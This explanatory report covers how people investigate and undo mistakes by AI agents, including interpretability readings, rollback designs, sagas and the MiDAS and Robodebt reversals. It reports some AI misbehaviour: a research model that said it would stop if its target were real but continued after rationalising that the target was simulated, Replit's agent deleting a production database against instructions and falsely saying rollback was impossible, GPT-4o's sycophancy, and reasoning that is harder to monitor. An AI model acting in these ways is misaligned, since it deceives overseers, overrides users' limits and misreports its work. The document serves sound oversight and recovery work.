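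The internal research model gave similar results. Asked whether it would proceed if it knew its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it then continued with its task, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed a stable rationalisation signal. Anthropic found no reliable sign of this signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. The comparison is useful but doesn't rule out the harmless explanation, because a model that stops has no reason to write a justification for continuing. At a rate of 10 in 210, Anthropic would also have needed about 60 answers where the model stopped for the absence of the signal to be meaningful evidence.

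A better comparison would be to ask the model to defend a plainly correct conclusion, such as that a test server with a made-up address is not a real company. If the NLA still described the answer as building a justification, that description would not be evidence of bad faith.

Anthropic calls its activation evidence inconclusive by itself and only "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It gives the evidence some weight because the model's contradictory answers to questions suggest the same thing. This assessment seems right. A reader who saw only the quoted descriptions would probably be far more convinced than the numbers justify.

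### The state of the tools in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team now works mainly on uses like this one. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is going better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translations on its deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

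One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators may therefore depend more on activations, even if the tools for reading them are not yet good enough.

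### Testing whether a reading is true

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn that tools for reading activations have the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

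A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, so a probe can learn from that information alone. The developer should therefore run the same analysis on a random network and on the text alone. If the probe does as well on either of these as on the real model's activations, it has not revealed anything about how the model made its decision. More generally, Méloux and colleagues want investigators to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and a clear alternative to test it against.

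Stronger tests use models in which the answer is known. Before their main experiment, Oldfield and colleagues sometimes added a random list of numbers to a model's activations and sometimes subtracted it. Their monitor could tell which they had done, and it must have used the activations because the text contained no clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test closer to a real investigation, on a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. AI investigators equipped with NLAs found the root cause more often than those using other methods, and could do so without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment.

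Investigators can't directly check whether a model suspects it is being tested, but they can check whether NLA readings change when that suspicion should. The readings indicated suspicion more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often after researchers made the tests more realistic. They also indicated it in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. In those two sessions, the NLA had again described the subject of the text rather than the model's beliefs.

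The other way to test a reading is to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. For the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the NLA's description, and changed related words too. They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the new lines made little sense.

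In that test, putting the idea of a mouse into the activations might make the word more likely regardless of what the model had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were *penalised*, and applied the difference at one token of the formula. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than it did after a random change. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description had probably captured something that affected the model's choice.

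The shop's developer could do the same with the odd refund. Suppose an NLA's descriptions, just before the payment request, repeatedly mention that the customer sounds upset and deserves an exception. The developer could edit that theme out, apply the difference, and rerun the model several hundred times from the point where it wrote that the grinder was outside the 30-day window. If payments become less common, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the theme probably influenced the decision. This wouldn't show whether the agent thought the rules allowed exceptions.

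Before relying on the NLA, the developer could test it by training a copy of the agent to approve late refunds for upset customers, mixing it with several normal copies, and asking investigators who don't know which is which to find the fault. The normal copies are needed to check for false positives, because a tool that indicates a hidden motive in every model is useless. Even a good result would leave some doubt, since a tendency deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

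## Undoing what the system did

The shop can start recovering its money before it knows why the agent paid. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *STRATUS* that engineers who run large online services usually stop a failure first and look for its cause later. For example, they might move work off a faulty machine without knowing which part has failed. But the shop does need to know what each of the agent's actions changed and whether anyone can undo the change.

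### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort an agent's actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them. The table below applies these classes to the refund agent.

| Class | Example | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless to repeat | Looking up an order | Nothing to undo; look it up again if necessary |
| Reversible | Changing an order's status to "refunded" | Restore the old status |
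| Compensable | Paying an £85 refund | Charge the £85 back, and accept any fee |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a customer's complaint | None; limit the harm |

A *compensating action* is a new action that offsets an earlier one that can't be erased. A chargeback, for example, leaves two payments in the bank's records instead of none, and the customer may be annoyed.

Zhai and colleagues call the harmless class *idempotent* and use the word only for actions that change nothing. Programmers usually apply it more broadly, to any action that has the same effect whether it happens once or twice. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent in that sense, but if the refund was wrong, somebody still has to change the status back.

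An action's class depends on its circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup and irreversible if there isn't. A single action can also have several effects. If changing the status to "refunded" automatically sends the customer an email, restoring the old status will not unsend it. The shop should therefore class each action by the effect that is hardest to undo.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the way to make undoing easier is to change the tools, for example by adding a cancel option for payments, or to reorder the work so that irreversible steps come last.

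Another option is to block actions that would be hard to undo. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that, before an agent takes each action, looks for a way to reverse it. An action scores close to 1 if it can be reversed exactly, lower if it can only be compensated for, depending on what would be lost, and 0 if it is irreversible. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks anything below 0.8.

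Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six models. The agents' task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. For the retailer, they fell with five of the six models, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure only completed tasks, so they don't show any harm the blocking may have prevented. But a shop that refused every action it couldn't cleanly reverse would have trouble paying refunds.

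### Snapshots, versions and staging

A *snapshot* is a copy of a whole system at one moment. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a product from the software company Rubrik that uses snapshots to roll back an agent's changes to files, databases and settings. Snapshots work well for disasters such as a deleted database, but poorly for scattered mistakes. Restoring last night's copy to remove 160 bad refunds would also remove every order customers had placed since.

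*Versioned data* keeps the old value of each record whenever a new one replaces it, along with the time and author of the change. The shop could restore one order without changing the others. This takes more storage and some care in the design, but for the refund agent it is much more useful than a nightly snapshot.

*Staging* holds an action before it takes effect. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent files job reports and might overwrite a good record with a bad one. A second agent puts new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake. The shop could similarly hold refunds until the evening, run its date check over the whole batch, and cancel the late ones before any money moved. Customers would wait a few hours longer, but that seems worthwhile to make a compensable action reversible.

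An agent can also have an ordinary script make critical changes. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that such a script can write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact steps to restore it. The script writes this file before making the change, so the record does not depend on what the agent saves.

### Sagas

Some tasks consist of several changes that belong together. Suppose a customer returns a kettle for store credit. The agent has to open a credit account for her, put £30 in it, mark the kettle as returned, and email her. If the kettle's record is locked, the agent cannot finish, and the customer has £30 of credit for a kettle that the shop's records still show as hers.

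Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a way to handle long database tasks of this kind. A *saga* is a task split into smaller transactions, each with a compensating transaction prepared for it. Either all the steps succeed, or the software compensates for the ones that did. If *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ have succeeded and *T*₄ fails, the software runs their compensating actions in reverse order:

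*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

The order matters because later steps often rely on earlier ones. In the kettle example, the software has to take the £30 out of the credit account before closing it. The email has no good compensating action, so the software should send it last, when no other step can fail.

A compensating action can fail too. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) require compensation to finish once it starts, because stopping halfway would leave a worse mess. The shop's harness would have to keep retrying the compensation or pass it to a person.

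Garcia-Molina and Salem mainly wanted to stop long tasks from tying up a database and delaying shorter ones. In their design, compensation undoes the completed steps of a task that stopped partway through. Korth and colleagues extend it to transactions that finished normally and only later turned out to be wrong, which is the shop's situation. Their compensating actions may do more than reverse the original. For example, cancelling an airline booking may also give the seat to somebody on the waiting list.

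Sometimes only part of a run needs to be undone. Zhai and colleagues studied cases where users change their instructions while an agent is working. Their software finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, goes back to just before it, and keeps everything earlier. In tests with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as starting again, while discarding roughly a fifteenth as much finished work.

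### A balance that has changed since

A mistake is harder to undo once somebody has relied on it. Suppose a customer has £50 of store credit, and the agent wrongly adds £30, making £80. The customer spends £60 on a toaster, leaving £20, and a clerk discovers the error the next morning.

The clerk could restore the balance to £50, its value before the mistake. But that would erase the purchase from her account, so she would have both the toaster and £50 of credit. Or the clerk could subtract the £30 that the agent added, which would leave a balance of −£10. The table compares these remedies with doing nothing, with the toaster valued at its selling price.

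| Remedy | Credit | Credit plus toaster | Shop's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £20 | £80 | £30 |
| Restore the old balance | £50 | £110 | £60 |
| Subtract the £30 | −£10 | £50 | None, if she repays the £10 |

Restoring the old balance is worse than leaving the mistake alone. Subtracting the £30 gives the correct balance, but the shop still has to decide what to do about the £10 shortfall. It could ask the customer for the money, take it from her next refund, or write it off. If the toaster has not left the warehouse, the shop could also cancel the sale. Writing off the £10 seems reasonable, since the mistake was the shop's and the customer probably spent the credit in good faith, but a person should set that policy before any software applies it to thousands of accounts.

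The clerk can subtract the right amount only if the software saved the old balance when the agent changed it. A log entry that read "balance set to £80" would not show how much of the £80 was wrong. By the next morning the account shows £20, and so would a snapshot from that night.

Korth and colleagues call compensation *sound* when it has worked completely, meaning that the result is the same as if the wrong transaction had never taken place and only the later ones had run. Suppose the customer had bought a £40 toaster instead. Her balance would have fallen from £80 to £40, and subtracting the £30 would leave £10. Without the agent's mistake, her balance would have fallen from £50 to £10, so the compensation is sound.

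The £60 purchase fails this test, because the shop's software would have refused the sale if the credit had been only £50. Korth and colleagues prove that compensation is sound if each compensating step can be swapped with each later step without changing the result. Additions and subtractions can be swapped, but a purchase that first checks the balance may be accepted or refused depending on when the correction happens.

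Unsound compensation can still be acceptable. In another of their examples, 95 of a flight's 100 seats are booked. A booking for five fills the plane, so the airline turns away a party of three. When the airline cancels the booking for five, the flight goes back to 95 bookings, but the party of three has still been turned away. Korth and colleagues accept this result, though an airline that kept the party's details could offer them the seats.

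The shop therefore has to trace what happened after each mistake. It can start with the values the agent wrongly wrote, list the later actions that used them, and do the same for whatever those actions changed. The toaster sale may have earned the customer loyalty points and prompted an order to the supplier. If the shop cancels the sale, it should probably remove the points too, but the new stock may be worth keeping.

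Someone should pause the refund agent's access to an account during this work. Otherwise the agent could change the balance after a clerk reads it but before she corrects it.

### Agents that undo their own work

Chen and colleagues built STRATUS, a group of AI agents that repair faults in cloud services. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it, attempt a repair and undo the repair if necessary. Only one agent may change the service at a time.

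Before each change, the software saves the state of whatever the repair agent is about to alter and pushes it onto a stack. The undo agent works down the stack, reversing the newest change first, as in a saga. If a command can't be undone, the software blocks it or substitutes one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

After at most 20 commands, the software measures how badly the service is doing:

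severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* set how much each problem counts. If the severity is higher after the repair than before it, or the service has crashed, the undo agent restores the earlier state and the repair agent can try something else. In one example, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30, and undoing the repair brings the severity back to 15.

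Chen and colleagues prove that no completed attempt can leave the severity above its starting level. The proof assumes that undoing restores the earlier state exactly, which they admit is hard to guarantee in practice. Customers would also face a severity of 30 until the undo agent finished. A repair that lost data without setting off an alert would count as a success, because the formula covers only what the software measures.

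They tested three versions on 13 problems, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then retry | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undoing | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless the agent first cleaned up after its failed attempt. The sample is small, but a gap of six problems out of 13 is hard to dismiss. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. That result is less convincing because in eight problems it took advantage of artificial faults that disappeared when it restarted the failed components, whereas many real faults would return.

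*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software for longer engineering tasks. Each time the model makes a decision, the software saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and the files in its working folder. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the context and files together, then adds the note to the context so that the agent doesn't repeat the failed approach.

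In one task, an agent had to repair some software and catalogue a set of image files, including six deliberately broken ones that had to stay broken. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. An agent without AgentRewind made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals, so it failed the task. Another agent restarted from scratch, which restored the files but erased its finished repairs each time, and it failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the program, kept its repairs, and finished the task.

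Zhuang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The figures below are for GPT-5.4 on 82 tasks.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files did worse than not rewinding at all, as the agent then worked from an outdated description of its files. Rewinding without a note also did worse, probably because the agent kept making the same mistake.

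In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 failed runs and had agents try each one again from the same point. Agents that could rewind rescued 15 of them, while agents that could only continue rescued 4.

These gains may be smaller elsewhere. Zhuang and colleagues built the 82 tasks themselves, and on an existing benchmark, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. After each failed submission, the agent also received a message about the first requirement it had not met. The refund agent gets no such message after a wrong payment, so nothing would prompt it to rewind. AgentRewind covers only the files in one folder and cannot reverse a payment or a request to an outside service.

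Restoring an agent does not help if it will make the same decision again. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to examine 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. If the shop restored its agent to its state just before the grinder refund without removing the note about 60 days, the agent would probably pay the £85 again.

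### Paying twice after a restore

Restoring an agent can also cause new damage. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint, the agent pays a refund, and the harness crashes before recording the result. When the harness restarts from the checkpoint, the agent's context contains no sign of the payment, so the agent pays again.

Ordinary software guards against duplicate payments with a *request identifier*, a unique code attached to each payment request. If the bank receives the same code twice, it makes one payment and returns the original result the second time. This works only if the retry carries the same code. After a restore, an agent writes its request afresh and may well make up a new code, in which case the bank treats the request as a new payment.

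In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent making transfers through a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials in which they restored it from a checkpoint taken before the payment, and in none of the 10 without a restore. They used a single model and deliberately placed the checkpoint where it would cause the fault, so the result shows that the fault can happen, but not how often. They also worry about people provoking such crashes on purpose, but an accidental crash at the wrong moment can also cause a double payment.

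The simplest protection is to have the harness, not the model, create the identifier. It should use facts that stay the same on a retry, such as the order and the item. An identifier computed from the model's request could change if the model wrote "£85.00" instead of "£85", or worded the reason differently. Using the order number alone would block a legitimate second refund for another item in the same order.

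The harness should also keep a record of *released effects*, which are actions that have already reached the outside world. A restore must not change this record. Sharif's draft standard requires one entry before each payment and one after, and these entries would work as the record if the second included the bank's reply. If a restored agent requests a payment that is already in the record, the harness returns the saved reply and does not pay again. If the record has no reply for that payment, the harness checks with the bank before paying.

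Zheng and colleagues propose a more general version, in which a model judges whether a new request is effectively the same as an old one. A changed timestamp would not matter, but a different recipient would stop the action until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. They have not built or tested this, and the model could misjudge a request. For refunds, ordinary code that compares the order, item and amount should be enough.

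A restore can also return a used approval, such as a manager's one-time approval for a late refund, to the agent's context. In both of two trials, a simulated service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected them.

Zheng and colleagues also examined 12 widely used agent frameworks and coding tools. None guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Users had reported repeated charges with n8n, repeat emails with CrewAI, and tools that ran a second time when LangGraph resumed a paused task. Google warns in the documentation for its own framework that rewinding a session does not undo effects outside it. User reports don't show how common these faults are, and developers may have fixed some since. But a shop that buys a framework with a "restore" button should assume that it must prevent duplicate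 payments itself.

### How much research covers rollback

Research on agents that keep information between sessions has paid little attention to undoing the agents' decisions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on the subject. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27, about 6%, provided a way to roll back decisions that the information had affected. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had gone bad, or what resources it required.

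Ding and colleagues describe their figures as estimates from a selected collection. The collection includes surveys and benchmarks, which nobody would expect to contain a rollback mechanism, so the share among working systems is probably higher than 6%. But many of their searches targeted rollback and related topics, which should have raised the count. The absence of recovery rates is more worrying, because a shop choosing between two memory systems could not learn from this research which one recovers better from a bad note.

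### The rollback that Replit's agent ruled out

A working rollback is useless if people don't know they have it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database after he had told it to make no changes. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had ruled out a rollback and told him it had destroyed every version of the database, but both statements were wrong.

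A Replit spokesman later told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim. In response, the company had the agent search Replit's documentation before answering such questions. According to Fortune (2025), Replit also began separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases is the most important change because it protects production data even when the agent is wrong.

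If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have spent days re-entering the data. A later rollback could then have erased that work. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, warns that a rollback removes everything after the chosen point, including the user's own edits, database changes and the conversation with the AI.

Rolling back would remove the conversation, which is the main evidence of why the agent deleted the database. Anyone in Lemkin's position should first stop the agent, then copy the conversation and the damaged database somewhere else, and then roll back. They should ask the hosting company which backups exist, or check for themselves, whatever the agent has told them.

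### Effects that nobody can undo

Korth and colleagues set aside actions they call "real", such as dispensing money or firing a missile, because no later transaction can return the world to its earlier state. Most of a refund agent's irreversible actions disclose information to the wrong person.

Suppose the agent accidentally emails a customer the access key for the shop's payment account. Deleting the message from the shop's outbox doesn't remove the customer's copy, but the shop can cancel the key and issue a new one. It should then check the payment company's records for any payments it doesn't recognise since the email was sent. It may be able to reverse some of them.

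The order of these steps can matter. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, programmers have mistakenly saved passwords in a software project's history. The agent has to recover each password so that the company can replace it, and then remove every trace of the passwords from the history. But the history also holds the only copy of some programmers' unfinished work, which the agent would permanently destroy if it cleaned up first. The agent should therefore rescue the work before it removes anything. The company should replace the passwords without waiting for the clean-up, because somebody may already have copied them.

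Personal information is harder to contain because facts such as a customer's medical history can't be replaced. If the agent sent one customer's complaint about a faulty blood-pressure monitor to another customer, the shop could check that the agent had not sent it to anyone else and ask the recipient to delete it. It should also tell the customer who complained, because she may know of risks that the shop doesn't, such as the recipient being her neighbour.

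A false message can be corrected, but people may already have acted on it. If the agent had emailed 5,000 customers to say that the shop accepts returns for 60 days, a second email would stop most of them from relying on the first, but it would not help someone who had already bought a coffee grinder because of the longer returns period. The shop would have to decide whether to honour the promise for purchases made between the two emails. There would be fewer of these purchases if it sent the correction sooner.

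## Correcting a class of decisions and the model behind them

The clerk found the grinder refund by chance, and the shop may have thousands more like it. Those cases need the same treatment whether or not anybody has complained. The shop also has to stop the agent from creating more.

The governments of Michigan and Australia have had to reverse automated decisions on a much larger scale. Michigan's MiDAS was a conventional fraud-detection program and Australia's Robodebt mostly did simple arithmetic, but finding the wrong decisions, redoing them and repaying people would be much the same for an AI agent.

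### MiDAS and Robodebt

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency relied on MiDAS to decide that people had committed benefit fraud, often without staff involvement. The accused faced penalties, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), staff later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. They reversed 85% of the 40,195 that MiDAS had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator, or about 70% overall. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives an error rate of 93% from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

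Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over a period, a method called *income averaging*. But Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a man earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then nothing while he claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives him A$500 in every fortnight, so he would appear to have 13 fortnights of unreported income. If he could not explain the difference, he would get a bill for benefits he had been entitled to. Almost nobody on benefits who had an income earned the same amount all year, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

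The table below compares the two reversals. The Australian figures come from Manthorpe's report as Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (2021), and from two Federal Court of Australia decisions, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) and *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

| | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions | About 44,000 fraud findings | 525,648 debts, about 70% of those the programme raised |
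| Money involved | More than $20.8 million to refund | At least A$1.763 billion demanded from about 433,000 people, and about A$751 million collected |
| Main review finished | August 2017 | May 2020 |
| Later compensation | $20 million, approved in January 2024 | A$112 million, approved in 2021, and up to A$475 million more, approved in June 2026 |

### Finding every member of the class

Michigan reviewed every fraud finding from a fixed period, and Australia looked for every debt that relied on averaging. Defining the class by date or method, rather than by whether decisions look wrong, catches wrong decisions that look normal.

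Manthorpe found that the records of Services Australia, the agency behind Robodebt, had no marker showing which debts relied on averaging, so staff had to examine each debt by hand. They started with people whose records showed the same earnings fortnight after fortnight, which suggested averaging. In February 2020 they added more than 97,000 debts to the class, some from before the online system's launch and others that the first search had missed. In June the agency estimated that between 2,000 and 6,000 averaged debts might still be missing from the refunds, though Manthorpe could not tell how it had reached that figure. By October the agency had found 113 of them.

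The shop has much better records, so it can search for every request that the agent decided with the 60-day note in its context or without a delivery date. The search should include refusals, because an agent without the delivery date may also turn away customers who were on time. It should go back to when the earlier of the two faults appeared, even if nobody noticed a mistake until weeks later.

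It can be hard to tell which decisions belong to a class. The 2021 Robodebt settlement gave nothing to about 202,000 people whose debts the agency had calculated from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence that they had supplied in response to a Robodebt letter or an earlier averaged debt. The court considered their claims weak because this evidence was accurate. Excluding them from refunds is reasonable, but some had first received a false bill, which could itself have harmed them. The 2026 settlement offers those people A$1,000 if they can show that the bill harmed them.

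### Deciding again

While Services Australia's staff sorted the debts, the agency kept collecting each one until someone identified it as averaged. Manthorpe thought it should have paused them all, because briefly delaying the collection of a valid debt does far less harm than collecting an unlawful one. The agency replied that its software could not easily freeze only the debts from this programme. The shop should make sure it can pause chargebacks and refusals for a whole group of customers before it needs to.

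The new decision must not depend on the faulty one. In Michigan, investigators had already handled 22,589 of the cases, and the later review still reversed 44% of their findings. An investigator who starts with a computer's accusation may look mainly for evidence to support it. The error rate could have other explanations, but this risk is a good reason to hide the agent's decision from whoever reviews the case.

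The affected person's agreement is weak evidence too. Services Australia kept a separate category for people who had "agreed" that the averaged figures matched their earnings, and Manthorpe thought it should have frozen those debts immediately as well. Someone who no longer has payslips from five years earlier may accept a figure just to end the matter.

In most of the Michigan reversals, the person had been overpaid benefits but had not meant to cheat, so the original finding of fraud was wrong. The shop should likewise decide whether a refund was due separately from whether the customer was dishonest. In most cases its date check can show whether a refund was due, and staff can decide the rest from the original messages.

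### Telling people and repairing further harm

People affected by a bad decision often don't challenge it. Only 4,955 of Michigan's fraud findings, about 7%, went through appeals. Correcting only those would have left about 44,000 wrong findings in place. Some people may not have known there was anything to appeal. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) reports that one claimant, Teddy Broe, told the agency he had not received its earlier messages.

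An appeal didn't always prevent harm either. In December 2014 the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who appealed in time. The agency took his tax refund the following June, before resolving his case. It canceled its findings at the end of September and then returned his money.

Manthorpe recommended contacting everyone in the programme as soon as the problem became public, to explain that a review was under way and that they didn't need to do anything. He also wanted the agency to write to people who would not get a refund and tell them how to ask for a review. This would help find mistakes in the review itself.

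Returning the money doesn't repair all the harm caused by taking it. Michigan also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017). A lawsuit over the wrongful collections began in 2015, but the state's highest court did not confirm until 2022 that the claimants could seek damages. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of the $20 million settlement more than eight years after the lawsuit began. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the settlement covered only about 3,000 people.

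Australia's 2026 settlement lets most eligible people choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, which requires little or no evidence, and an individual assessment of further losses, including psychiatric illness. It also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the expected dates as October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 for the start of individual payments, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

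This two-track design would also suit the shop. It could refund every customer the agent wrongly refused, add a small credit, and let anyone with larger losses make a claim. It should keep its records after the first round of payments in case the payments need to be revised. Australia replaced its 2021 settlement after a royal commission, a public inquiry, released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they agreed to it.

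### Rights to contest a decision and to an explanation

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A refused refund for a coffee grinder is probably not significant enough to qualify, but a refused loan could be. Because the right covers only solely automated decisions, it might not apply if a system like MiDAS passed a case to an investigator who really examined it.

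The EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those for credit scoring. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and it can apply even if a human made the final decision. The deployer must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

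The right to an explanation under Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed only particular obligations and left the Act's general start date unchanged, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The right therefore appears to apply already. But deployers have no duty to keep logs until December 2027, so before then they may have little to base an explanation on.

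Both rights depend on people knowing about a decision and making the effort to question it. Michigan's appeal rate suggests that few will, so these rights can't replace a review of the whole class of decisions.

### Choosing a correction for the system

The shop and its developer have several ways to stop the agent from repeating its mistakes. Each leaves something uncorrected.

| Correction | What it can fix | What it may leave |
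|---|---|---|
| Changing the instructions | A missing or unclear rule | The model's underlying tendency |
| Clearing bad memory | A false note, such as the one about 60 days | Copies of the note, and whatever let the agent save it |
| Restoring an earlier model | A fault that arrived with an update | Older faults, bad memory, and the training method that caused the new fault |
| Retraining | A tendency that appears in many situations | Causes nobody has identified; it may also add new faults |
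| Removing training data and retraining | What the model learned from those examples | The same lesson in other examples |
| Editing the model's weights | One fact or behaviour | Other routes to the same behaviour, and damage to related abilities |

Instructions are the easiest to change, but a model may not keep following them. For example, Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 lost much of their effect within a few turns.

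*Machine unlearning* covers methods that try to make a model behave as if it had never learned from certain data. Retraining without the data is the most reliable method but takes the most computing power. Quicker methods adjust the trained model, but they may only suppress a behaviour, so that later training or a differently worded request can bring it back.

The shop rents its model, so it can make only the first three corrections, and the third only if the developer still offers the older version. For the grinder fault, it should clear the note and repair the harness, because no change to the model would restore a delivery date that the harness had cut off.

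### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI used two of these corrections on the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, which flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. According to its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback worked because the update had introduced the fault and OpenAI still had the older model. But it did not remove the cause, so the problem could have returned if OpenAI had trained the next version in the same way. One of the changes OpenAI suspected was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this signal had weakened another that had kept flattery in check. The rollback also did not help anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice.

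The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release it measured flattery. OpenAI therefore also needed a test for flattery, or it could have missed the same fault in a later model.

### Tracing a behaviour to training data

*Data attribution* means looking for the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes an experiment on OLMo 2 7B, a small model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Late in its training, the model learned from about 378,000 pairs of responses, each with one response marked as better. The model refused harmful requests before this stage, but afterwards it often complied if the request also included an instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words.

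The researchers collected 150 requests that the earlier version refused and the later version answered. They ran both responses through the earlier version and averaged its activations over each response. Subtracting the average for the refusal from the average for the harmful answer gave a list of numbers representing the change in behaviour. They averaged these lists over all 150 requests to get a single list, **b**. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one, which gave a list **d**. They then scored each pair by how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction:

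score = (**b**·**d**) / (‖**b**‖ × ‖**d**‖)

Here ‖**b**‖ is the length of **b**. If **b** were (3, 4), a training pair with **d** = (6, 8) would score 1, because it pushes the model in the same direction as **b**. A pair with (4, −3) would score 0, and one with (−3, −4) would score −1. In the experiment, the highest scores were about 0.59. In most of those pairs, the request was objectionable and the response that complied was marked as better than the refusal.

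A high score shows only a resemblance, so the researchers tested the cause by changing the data and repeating that stage of training.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap which response is marked as better | 78% |
| Remove all responses from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote them | 84% |

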